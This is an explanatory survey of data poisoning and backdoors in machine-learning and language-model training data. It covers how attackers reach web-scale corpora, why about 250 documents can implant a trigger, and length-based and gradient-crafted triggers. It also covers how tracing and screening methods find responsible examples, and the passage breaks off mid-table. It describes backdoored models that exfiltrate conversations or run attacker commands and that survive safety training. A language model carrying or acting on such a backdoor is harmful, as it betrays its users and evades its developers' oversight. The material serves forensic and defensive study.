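# Data poisoning and backdoors in training data, and whether attribution can find the responsible examples

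## Data poisoning, backdoors and the task of tracing them

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker alters some training examples or adds new ones so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Often the goal is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase in a prompt, a yellow square in the corner of a photograph, or a property such as the length of a text. The examples that the attacker added or altered are called poisoned, and the rest of the training set is called clean.

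Poisoning attacks are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known one to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. It dates the first backdoor attack to 2017, when researchers trained image classifiers to misread any picture with a small patch on it. Few cases have been documented outside the laboratory. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after Twitter users poisoned it in less than a day. At about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and somebody submitted near-copies of one ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that the service would misclassify it. All three systems trained continually on data that strangers sent them. Developers of large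 language models are exposed in a similar way, because they collect more text from the open web than anyone can read.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can change

Untargeted poisoning aims at general damage. An early attack on spam filters used spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on these messages began to throw out real mail. Victims tend to notice this kind of poisoning because ordinary accuracy drops. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on one or a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance, and leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. The chosen input might be a particular photograph, which the attacker does not need to alter afterwards.

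A backdoor affects more inputs, because it works on any input that carries the trigger. It is also harder to notice than general damage, since the model behaves normally on other inputs and standard evaluations are unlikely to include the trigger. But Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require the attacker to control both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. This helps an investigator somewhat, because if a backdoor caused the bad output, the trigger is in the input that produced it.

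Attacks also differ in what the attacker can alter. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort them into changes to the label only, the content only, or both. A backdoor attack on a traffic-sign classifier usually changes both: the attacker puts a sticker on pictures of stop signs and relabels them as speed limits. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the content, and every poisoned example has a label that looks correct. Some real pipelines restrict attackers in this way. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-scanning service, but antivirus engines label it. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples to work, but they remove the defender's easiest clue, because a reviewer who opens a single poisoned example finds nothing wrong with it.

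For a language model, the answer in a training example plays the role of the label, so an attack is clean-label if the answers all look right. Some authors use "dirty-label" and "backdoor" almost interchangeably, although clean-label backdoors exist. The attacker's goal is separate from what the attacker can alter, and researchers have studied most combinations of the two.

### Attacks that leave nothing in the training data

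A bad output may have a cause other than data poisoning, in which case there is no poisoned training example for an investigator to find.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves training alone and perturbs an input until the finished model gets it wrong. Prompt injection also happens at the time of use. The attacker hides instructions in text, such as a web page or an email, that a language model will read alongside its legitimate instructions. Some papers also speak of "poisoning" the document store from which a model retrieves passages before it answers, which can mislead. Those documents never enter training, so the responsible text is in the retrieved passages.

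Tampering with the weights is a harder case for attribution. An attacker can modify a model's parameters or publish a pre-trained model that already contains a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which such backdoors survive later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset). If the backdoor survives, a company that fine-tuned the model on clean data will find no responsible examples in its own files. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for tracing bad suggestions from code-completion models, but the method assumes that the pre-trained model is clean.

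Finally, models also make mistakes without being poisoned. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021), whose tracing system groups the training data into clusters and prunes the innocent ones, suggests a way to distinguish poisoning from ordinary mistakes and evasion attacks. Ordinary mistakes and evasion attacks depend on fine details of the model, so removing any large part of the training data should disrupt them, while a poisoned output should persist when clean data is removed. In tests on four kinds of evasion attack and on ordinary errors, with 100 events for each combination of attack and task, the method never misclassified one as poisoning. The tests covered only image and malware classifiers.

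### The tracing problem

Suppose poisoning caused a model to answer an input x with an output y. Given the pair (x, y), called the query, and the training set D, tracing means finding a subset S of D such that the same training procedure, run on D without S, would have produced a model that does not answer x with y.

This definition is too broad because S could be the whole training set, since a model trained on nothing has no learned behaviour. S should therefore also be as small as possible. But the smallest such set is generally smaller than the set the attacker planted. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a simple backdoor, while 100 were not. On those figures, if an attacker plants 500, deleting 250 leaves the backdoor in place and deleting 400 removes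 it, so the smallest sufficient deletion is somewhere in between. The smallest set is also not unique, because different selections of that size from the 500 should work about equally well.

A tracing method could therefore aim to find either a set of examples whose removal stops the behaviour or every example the attacker added. Experimenters nearly always score against the second target, because they planted the examples themselves and have the list. The two targets also differ in practice. In a face recognition experiment with eyeglasses as the trigger, Shan and colleagues' system missed about 3% of the poisoned photographs, mostly ones that contributed very little to the attack. When they repeated the attack without those photographs, its success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they left out an equally large random batch of poisoned photographs.

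In principle, one could find the responsible examples by retraining without each candidate subset in turn. Removing examples one at a time does not work, because poisoning is usually a group effect. If the data contain 250 poisoned examples, a model trained on 249 of them is still backdoored, so each example looks harmless when tested alone. Testing groups is infeasible because there are too many of them. Gao and colleagues mostly worked with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, and there are roughly 5 × 10^79 ways to choose 20 files from such a collection. A real investigator would not know that the number was 20. Every practical method has to replace retraining with something that takes less computation, and most of the disagreements in this field are about what these substitutes miss.

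The problem is also limited to one observed event. If two unrelated attackers have poisoned the same model, a tracer that starts from the first attacker's output should return the first attacker's examples, and Shan and colleagues count anything else as an error.

### What the investigator needs

To attempt any of this, an investigator must have:

- The training data, in the form that training actually used. This is less trivial than it sounds. Many large datasets are lists of links to other people's servers, and a page may have changed since the developer downloaded it. Publishing cryptographic hashes along with the links lets a later reader check for changes, though a hash cannot bring back the old page.
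- The model, and preferably checkpoints (copies of it saved during training), together with enough of the training procedure to repeat or imitate it.
- The query, meaning the exact input and output. A user's recollection that the assistant "said something strange about passwords" will probably have lost the trigger.

Not every method uses all of these. Gao and colleagues work from the fine-tuning data and one reported bad completion, and assume that users report honestly. They chose these inputs because, they argue, providers do not store the gradients (the directions in which each example pushed the model's parameters) from training. That fairly describes industrial practice, but anyone who has the data and the final model can compute gradients afresh if they are willing to do the extra computation.

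Tracing is impossible with only the finished model, because there are no training examples to search. An investigator can still look for a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods that try to reconstruct a trigger from the model's behaviour, and others that train a second model to recognise backdoored ones, which can require training thousands of models for comparison. If these methods succeed, the investigator learns that a backdoor exists and perhaps what triggers it. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial service has even less to work with. Few developers publish much about where their data came from, so in practice tracing has to be done by the developer or by a third party that the developer trusts with full access.

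### Is it backdoored, which examples did it, and who supplied them

Discussions of poisoned models often conflate three questions that have to be answered separately: whether a model has a backdoor, which training examples put it there, and who supplied those examples.

Reconstructing a trigger can show whether a model has a backdoor without identifying the data responsible. Tracing can also stop at the supplier of the data, leaving the individual examples unidentified. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model by sending model updates to a central server, while each keeps its data on its own systems. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes a server that saves the updates from selected rounds and, after a misclassification, uses them to identify the participants who sent harmful ones. *UTrace* (2024) also traces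 poisoning to the data's owner, in a related setting where cryptography hides the data from the people who run the model.

When all the data sits in one place, the difficulty is usually in finding out where the poisoned files came from. An investigator may have a good list of them but be unable to trace their source without a provenance record, a log of where each example originated and when it entered the data. Even with such a log, the named supplier may be a victim, because an intruder could have altered the files on the supplier's server or the developer's own. Shan and colleagues also warn of "false flag" attacks, which are designed to make tracing implicate an innocent provider. They want a human to confirm any finding before anyone acts on it, and they describe tamper-resistant provenance for training data as an open problem.

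### Scoring a list of suspects

Suppose a training set contains 250 poisoned examples. A tracing method flags 400 examples, and 200 of those turn out to be poisoned.

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, here 200 out of 400, or 50%. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged, here 200 out of 250, or 80%. The method missed 50 poisoned examples and flagged 200 clean ones.

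Papers sometimes report other figures, which can make a method look better than it is. If the same training set also has 80,000 clean examples besides the 250 poisoned ones, the false positive rate, which is the share of clean examples wrongly flagged, is 200 out of 80,000, or 0.25%. That looks excellent, even though half the examples the method flags are clean. Overall accuracy is a worse guide. The method classifies 99.69% of all examples correctly, but so does a method that flags nothing, because each makes 250 errors.

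Many methods give every example a score instead of producing a list, so somebody must decide how far down the ranking to cut. A short list tends to have high precision and low recall, and a long one the opposite. For example, if the top 100 contain 90 poisoned examples, the top 400 contain 200, and the last of the 250 is at rank 5,000, then precision at those three cuts is 90%, 50% and 5%, while recall is 36%, 80% and 100%. Plotting precision against recall for every possible cut gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUPRC, summarizes the ranking in one number. Here it is about 0.6 if the poisoned examples are evenly spread between the cuts, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking.

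A random ranking has an AUPRC of about the share of poisoned examples in the data, which varies between experiments. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which traces backdoors in language models from a single prompt, poisons 5% of 5,000 examples, so chance is about 0.05. With 250 poisoned examples among 80,250, chance is about 0.003, and an AUPRC of 0.3 is a much stronger result. AUPRC also differs from the more familiar AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Chance is always 0.5 for AUC, and when most examples are clean, many false alarms barely lower the score.

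A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the implanted behaviour. If 950 of 1,000 prompts with the trigger produce it, the rate is 95%. An investigator can check a list of suspected training examples by retraining the model without them and measuring the rate again.

How accurate the list must be depends on its use. Someone who only wants a clean model can delete all 400 flagged examples, because losing a quarter of one percent of the clean data hardly matters. The 50 poisoned examples that remain matter more. Gao and colleagues usually used 20 poisoned files in their experiments, so 50 could well be enough to keep a backdoor working. For removal, then, higher recall is worth a considerable loss of precision.

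When the list is used to accuse someone, precision matters more than recall. At 50% precision, half the items on the list came from people or companies that did nothing wrong, which is why Shan and colleagues treat high precision as a requirement for any forensic tool. Low recall is less serious because a few well-established examples may be enough to identify a source, though it can let accomplices escape if several suppliers worked together. Counting the listed examples by supplier may make a list with low precision usable. For example, if 200 poisoned examples all came from one vendor and 200 innocent ones came from a hundred others, the one vendor stands out. But the same count could implicate an innocent vendor if many of the false positives came from it, for instance because its honest data resembles the poison.

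## How a few poisoned examples implant a hidden behaviour

An attacker first has to get examples into the training data, and how hard this is depends on the stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. Post-training then turns this model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and continues with training on human preferences, or on tasks whose answers software can check. Pretraining is the most exposed stage because anyone can publish a web page. Fine-tuning data often come from contractors, public datasets or other models, so an attacker would have to be one of these suppliers or infiltrate one. Souly and colleagues think this is possible, but note that researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of poisoning the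 web.

### Routes into the training data

In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two ways to poison datasets collected from the web. Some datasets are only lists of links, so if a listed site's domain name lapses, an attacker can buy it and serve new content to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues cite the Carlini group's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining corpus. That would require Wikipedia to supply about 4% of Dolma. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts Wikipedia at only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer version. Counting documents instead of tokens hardly explains a sixtyfold gap, so editing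 Wikipedia is probably a less important route for poisoning recent corpora.

Graf and colleagues studied comment sections, which cover far more of the web. They estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random crawled page ends up in a training set as a product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

The researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers start from, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of pages, they replaced the real comments with their own text, then processed the copies with the tools used to build Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplied together, these rates imply that 0.13% of pages would carry a planted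 comment into the data, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to insert 250 poisoned documents. The researchers consider this feasible with automated posting. Online advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they would not work for this attack because the crawled text does not include them.

The researchers posted nothing on live websites, so their estimate doesn't account for any spam protection that isn't visible in a saved page. Other developers may also crawl and filter differently. This kind of poisoning would still be awkward to investigate, because the poisoned document would be a mostly harmless page and a provenance record would point to the site that hosted the comment, not the person who wrote it.

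Some people poison data openly, as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a loose movement to fill the web with misleading or corrupted material so that future models become less useful. Some artists use Nightshade, a tool that alters images almost invisibly to make them harder for a model to learn from. But TechRadar names no deployed model that these efforts have changed, and says that AI companies filter their data before training.

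The research from 2025 and 2026 does not confirm a backdoor in any language model that a company has released. Graf and colleagues simulated their route to the data, and Souly and colleagues write that they have not demonstrated an end-to-end attack. Both groups trained their own poisoned models. Their experiments show that outsiders can plausibly reach the data and that models learn from poisoned examples.

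### Why clean data might not dilute a backdoor

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. At each step, the training software computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples (the direction in which the model's error on those examples rises fastest) and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Poisoned documents all pair the trigger with the same behaviour, though they can differ in almost everything else. Each should therefore push the parameters partly in a shared direction, towards producing that behaviour when the trigger appears. The shared part of these pushes adds up across documents, while the rest largely cancels out.

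A toy model shows why clean data may do little to undo this. Suppose a classifier gives each input the score

s = w·x + v·t,

where x describes the ordinary content of the input, t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, and w and v are learned weights. The model gives the attacker's answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For a training example with target y, which is 1 for the attacker's answer and 0 for any other, the gradient of the standard loss with respect to v is

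(p − y)·t.

A clean example without the trigger has t = 0, so this gradient is zero and the example does not change v. Each poisoned example (t = 1, y = 1) raises v by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The size of v therefore depends on how many poisoned examples the model trains on and hardly at all on their share of the data. Clean examples still change w, which affects how large v must be for the model to give the attacker's answer.

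A real network has no single parameter reserved for the trigger. Training on clean text changes parameters that the backdoor also uses, so it should weaken the backdoor, but slowly.

General damage to a model follows a different pattern, in which the share of poisoned data matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality grew roughly as a power of ε. They also proved that, under smooth textbook conditions, poisoning shifts the best parameters by about

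−ε H⁻¹ g,

where g is the difference between the gradients of the poisoned and the clean data, and H is the curvature of the clean loss. If somebody doubles the clean data and adds no poison, ε halves and so does the shift.

But the proof assumes that the clean loss curves upwards in every direction. In the toy model, clean examples without the trigger give a loss that is flat along v, so H has no inverse and the formula does not apply. The poisoned examples alone then determine the value v moves towards, however small ε is. This is an argument from Halder and colleagues' mathematics, not one of their results, because they did not measure backdoors.

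### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues tested whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random and ran every configuration with three random seeds.

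The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a certain string, the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and the attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens:

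| Parameters | Training tokens at the standard ratio | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data falls more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the result changes little. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of every size, especially with 500 poisoned documents.

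The pattern held for two other behaviours. In one experiment, the researchers resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success rate. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

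### How far the experiments support the explanation

The Llama experiment is probably the best evidence that clean data hardly dilute a backdoor, because the model stayed the same while the clean data grew a hundredfold. Training on clean data before the poison does not seem to protect a model either. Souly and colleagues took copies of Pythia from early in, halfway through and near the end of its pretraining, and trained each on batches containing only poisoned examples, at the same learning rate. About four batches were enough for a high success rate in every case.

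If the explanation is right, clean examples that contain the trigger should weaken a backdoor. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MetaBackdoor* using input length as the trigger, which ordinary data can easily match by accident. They added correctly answered examples of the triggering length to poisoned fine-tuning data. A backdoor tied to one exact length worked on 97% of triggered inputs with 20 of these counterexamples and on 78% with 100. A backdoor that responded to every input above a certain length fell only from 98% to 95%. The researchers think this is because the model learns the second backdoor from a much wider range of inputs, so a hundred counterexamples look like exceptions.

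The shared direction is more of a conjecture, since these experiments measured the models' behaviour and not the gradients of individual poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues complicate the picture with their finding that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, so putting many poisoned examples in one step wastes some of them, but they leave this to future work.

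They also suggest a somewhat different reason why the number of poisoned examples needed in pretraining stays constant. Extra clean data may dilute the poison a little, while larger models make up for it by learning from fewer examples. The two accounts are compatible, and there is separate evidence that model size matters. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of text with 0.1% poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer's terminal. The backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They counted a triggered prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced that command. The most effective version of the backdoor succeeded on 13% of triggered prompts in the smallest model, 52% in the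 middle one and 93% in the largest.

Souly and colleagues argue that if dilution is weak and larger models learn faster, attacks on larger models may become easier. But their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models have, and they tested only a few simple behaviours. The figure of 250 poisoned documents applies to making a model produce gibberish when it has had no post-training.

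The 2026 papers by the other groups did not repeat that experiment either. Graf and colleagues took 250 as the number an attacker would aim for. Hu and colleagues give some reason to think that other backdoors need many more documents. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, their 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 200 times as many poisoned documents, it did so on 20%. These runs differ from the gibberish experiment in behaviour, trigger and later training, so it is unclear which of these differences raises the number of documents needed.

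### Poisoned examples that do not resemble their effect

The gibberish backdoor would be comparatively easy to trace because every poisoned document contains the trigger. An investigator who has the query and guesses which part of it is the trigger can search the data for it, whereas other attacks leave less to search for.

In a clean-label attack, for example, the attacker can add a small mark to photographs but can't control their labels. If the attacker marks only pictures of dogs, the model can learn that the mark predicts "dog", and may later call a marked cat a dog. The toy model also suggests why this tends to take more examples. The push on v is proportional to 1 − p, and when the picture already looks like a dog, p is close to 1, so the push is small. If an investigator asks which training examples taught the model to say "dog", the correct answer includes thousands of ordinary dog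 pictures as well as the marked ones.

A trigger can also be the length of the input. A language model needs information about the order of its tokens, and from this it can infer how long the input is. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models to give the attacker's answer when the input was a certain length, above a certain length, or within a range of lengths. Ninety poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%. To check that the models used position, they spaced the position numbers of short inputs further apart without changing the words. At normal spacing, the model gave the attacker's answer to 24% of these inputs, which is how often that answer was correct. This rose to 82% at double spacing and 100% at triple spacing.

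With a length trigger, a conversation can set off the backdoor just by getting long enough. In one test, the backdoored model tried to email the conversation history to an outside address, and did so correctly in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and 75% of those over 700. An investigator who receives only the user's last message would not see the trigger, and searching for suspicious words would not help even with the full conversation. Searching for training examples of the right length would turn up many harmless ones. However, inputs slightly off the target length partly set off the backdoor, so an investigator who suspects length can test for it by shortening or lengthening the input and watching for a change in behaviour.

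A hidden behaviour can be implanted even when no training example shows it. In *Winter Soldier* (ICLR 2026), Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues taught language models secret responses to secret prompts, though neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the training text. They used the model's gradients to construct other text that had this effect, and needed less than 0.005% of the training tokens. This can work because two quite different texts can push the model's parameters in similar directions. They designed the technique to let a dataset's owner plant a secret in it and later test whether somebody else's model trained on it. If an attacker used the same technique, searching for training documents that resemble the bad output would fail. Finding the responsible documents would require measuring how each one affected the model.

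### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and this text may carry information beyond its visible content. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. In one example, they instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output containing anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked for its favourite animal, the student's answer was often cats.

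Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect much more fragile than it first appeared. LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of these matrices and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The prompt used in fine-tuning worked much like a trigger, although nobody had chosen it as one. In one case with a teacher that loved wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under that prompt and in 13% with no system prompt, against a baseline of 9%.

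They found no effect in Llama 3.1, one of the model families they tested. But Cloud and colleagues had reliably seen the effect in OpenAI models they fine-tuned through the company's service. OpenAI does not publish how that service works, so the LoRA explanation remains untested there.

Subliminal learning currently looks like an unreliable way to attack a model. It could still mislead an investigation, because a developer might pass on a trait by accident and no individual list of numbers looks suspicious. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work that traced the effect to the few positions where the teacher and student would have predicted different digits. The effect vanished when the researchers excluded these positions from training. Finding them requires knowing which model wrote the data and still having access to it, so a provenance record for model-generated text should list the model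 and its instructions.

### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues continued to train their backdoored language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the attack success rate fell slowly. The speed depended on how they had distributed the poisoned examples, but they could not explain the pattern from only three cases. After heavy poisoning, the model sometimes switched language on strings that merely resembled the trigger. Further clean text quickly corrected these mistakes while the backdoor remained. This helps the attacker, because an evaluator would be less likely to find the backdoor by chance.

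Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose may not remove a backdoor either. Wen and colleagues taught a model to reveal its system prompt at a certain length and then fine-tuned it to sort news articles by topic. The attack still worked about 40% of the time, and accuracy on the new task was normal.

Safety training is a harder test because it targets bad behaviour directly. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned two kinds of backdoor into a model from Anthropic's Claude family. According to Souly and colleagues, both survived standard post-training, and survived better in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought. But the researchers inserted these backdoors deliberately and at a late stage, so the result is weak evidence about backdoors planted by a few documents in a pretraining corpus.

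Early results were mixed on whether backdoors planted in pretraining data survive post-training. Yiming Zhang and colleagues, also in 2024, found that backdoors that made models output gibberish survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but those that made models comply with harmful requests mostly did not. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining did not survive post-training.

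Hu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence so far that a backdoor can survive later training on clean data. Their most effective backdoor worked on 92% of triggered prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91% after training on safety preferences and 93% after reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. Without the trigger, the agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks.

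Graf and colleagues found something closer to the opposite. They poisoned pretraining data with comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion, kept less than 15%. Model size alone cannot explain the disagreement, because the two studies used models of overlapping sizes. A more likely reason is that this bias has no trigger. Clean text about aircraft makers addresses the same questions as the poison, so training on it can correct the bias. Clean text rarely contains a trigger, so it has less chance to correct a triggered behaviour. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two groups also measured success differently.

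In the agent experiments, the trigger was any file path that contained a certain company's name. The backdoor worked about as well on paths that appeared in no poisoned document (92.0%) as on paths that did (92.2%), so an investigator may not find the exact path from a query in any poisoned document. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose also worked far better than sample conversations that demonstrated it, so the responsible documents may not look like an agent's output.

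Second, the backdoor was hardly visible after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. The behaviour emerged only when clean fine-tuning taught the model that format. An investigator who compared saved checkpoints would see the bad behaviour appear during fine-tuning and might blame the fine-tuning data, although every poisoned document was in the pretraining corpus.

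## Screening a training set before any attack has been seen

Screening means searching a newly assembled dataset for poisoned examples without a bad output to start from. The developer does not know whether the data contains a trigger or what one would look like, so they can only look for some statistical difference between poisoned examples and the rest.

That difference rarely shows in the raw data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, ran their test directly on the pixels of poisoned photographs and found the signal too weak to detect, because ordinary photographs differ from one another far more than a small mark changes any of them. The main screens therefore use a model, and measure either how the model represents each example or how training on that example would change the model.

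### Outliers in a model's representations

Each layer of an image classifier turns the image into a list of numbers, called a representation. The later layers mostly keep what helps to choose a label. Since a trigger is very good evidence for the attacker's label, training should amplify it, and the representations of poisoned images should end up some distance from those of clean images with the same label.

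Tran and colleagues train a model on the suspect data and then examine one label at a time. Let r_i be the representation of example i, and r̄ the average for its label. They find the direction v along which the representations vary most, and give each example the outlier score

τ_i = ((r_i − r̄)·v)².

They delete the examples with the highest scores and retrain from scratch.

The method assumes that v, the leading direction of variation, points towards the poison. Suppose a fraction ε of a label's examples are poisoned, and the averages of the poisoned and clean groups differ by Δ. The poison then adds variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² in the direction of Δ. If this is large compared with the natural variation, v turns towards Δ and the poisoned examples get extreme scores. The researchers prove that the two groups separate when

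‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the averages must be about 11σ apart.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels and 5,000 images per label. The triggers were single pixels or small shapes. When 250 poisoned images were added to one label, the screen missed at most one of them in 13 of 18 runs. In the worst run it missed 57, but the retrained model gave the attacker's label to only 2% of triggered images, down from 74%. The rate was 1.2% for a model trained without poisoned images.

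The method produces many false positives by design. The user sets an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, and the algorithm removes 1.5 times that number from every label. With a bound of 250 and ten labels, it removes 375 images per label, or 3,750 in total. At most 250 of these (under 7%) are poisoned, and the rest make up about 7% of the clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images was still between 92% and 93%.

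### Two clusters under one label

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also train on the suspect data, but look for groups instead of a direction. They reason that a backdoored model uses different features to label a real speed-limit sign than to give the same label to a stop sign with a sticker on it. The difference should be visible in the last hidden layer's activations, which are the values that layer computes. For each label, they compress the activations to fewer dimensions and split them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

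In Chen and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, poisoned and legitimate examples landed in different clusters more than 99% of the time. But k-means always returns two clusters, even when all the data are clean, so someone still has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the clusters' sizes, because examples under a clean label tended to split roughly in half while poison formed a smaller cluster, or using the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. They also propose a slower check, retraining without one cluster and seeing how the new model classifies it. The new model should still classify most genuine speed-limit signs as speed-limit signs, but it should classify the stop signs with stickers as stop signs.

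Later work is less encouraging. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the clusters separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), the silhouette scores of clean sets overlapped with those of sets containing triggered images, and many clean sets scored higher. The triggers in that test were weaknesses the researchers had found in ordinary models, so the result is weak evidence of how often the method misses planted poison. It does show that clean sets can score high enough that they could be mistaken for poisoned ones.

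### Gradients of fine-tuning examples

Both methods first sort the data by label, which is awkward for a language model because its training answers are free text. Two newer filters for fine-tuning data use gradients instead. Each uses the model from before fine-tuning to compute the gradient of the loss on each example with respect to the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

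Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) introduce a filter called GraCeFul in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*. It applies a discrete cosine transform to each training example's gradient, which separates broad patterns from fine detail, and keeps only the broadest 1/64 of the result. It then reduces this to 32 numbers per example, groups the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one. The filter assumes that poisoned examples have similar gradients, because a backdoor maps many different inputs to one response, and that the attacker poisoned less than half of the data.

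Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid clustering and score each example separately. They take the 16 largest singular values of part of the gradient matrix, which measure how strongly the gradient acts in its 16 main directions. Dividing each value by their sum gives shares p_1 to p_16, and the score is the normalized entropy

H = −(Σ p_j log p_j) / log 16.

H is close to 0 if one direction dominates and equals 1 if all 16 are equally strong. The researchers expect poisoned examples to score higher, because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and response from each one, which should spread the example's gradient over more directions. They plot the distribution of scores, look for two peaks, and flag every example that scores above the valley between them.

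Zhao and colleagues compared the two filters on four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples, using the open 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B. They poisoned 10% of each dataset with four kinds of trigger, and also ran the filters on unpoisoned data. The precision figures below are derived from their reported recall and F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The ranges cover the four triggers.

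| Dataset | GraCeFul: recall; precision | GradSentry: recall; precision | Flagged by GraCeFul when all data are clean | Flagged by GradSentry when all data are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 89–90%; 100% | 100%; 54–58% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 100%; 100% | 100%; over 99% | 4.3% | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 99–100%; 100% | 100%; over 99% | 22.4% | 0.06% |
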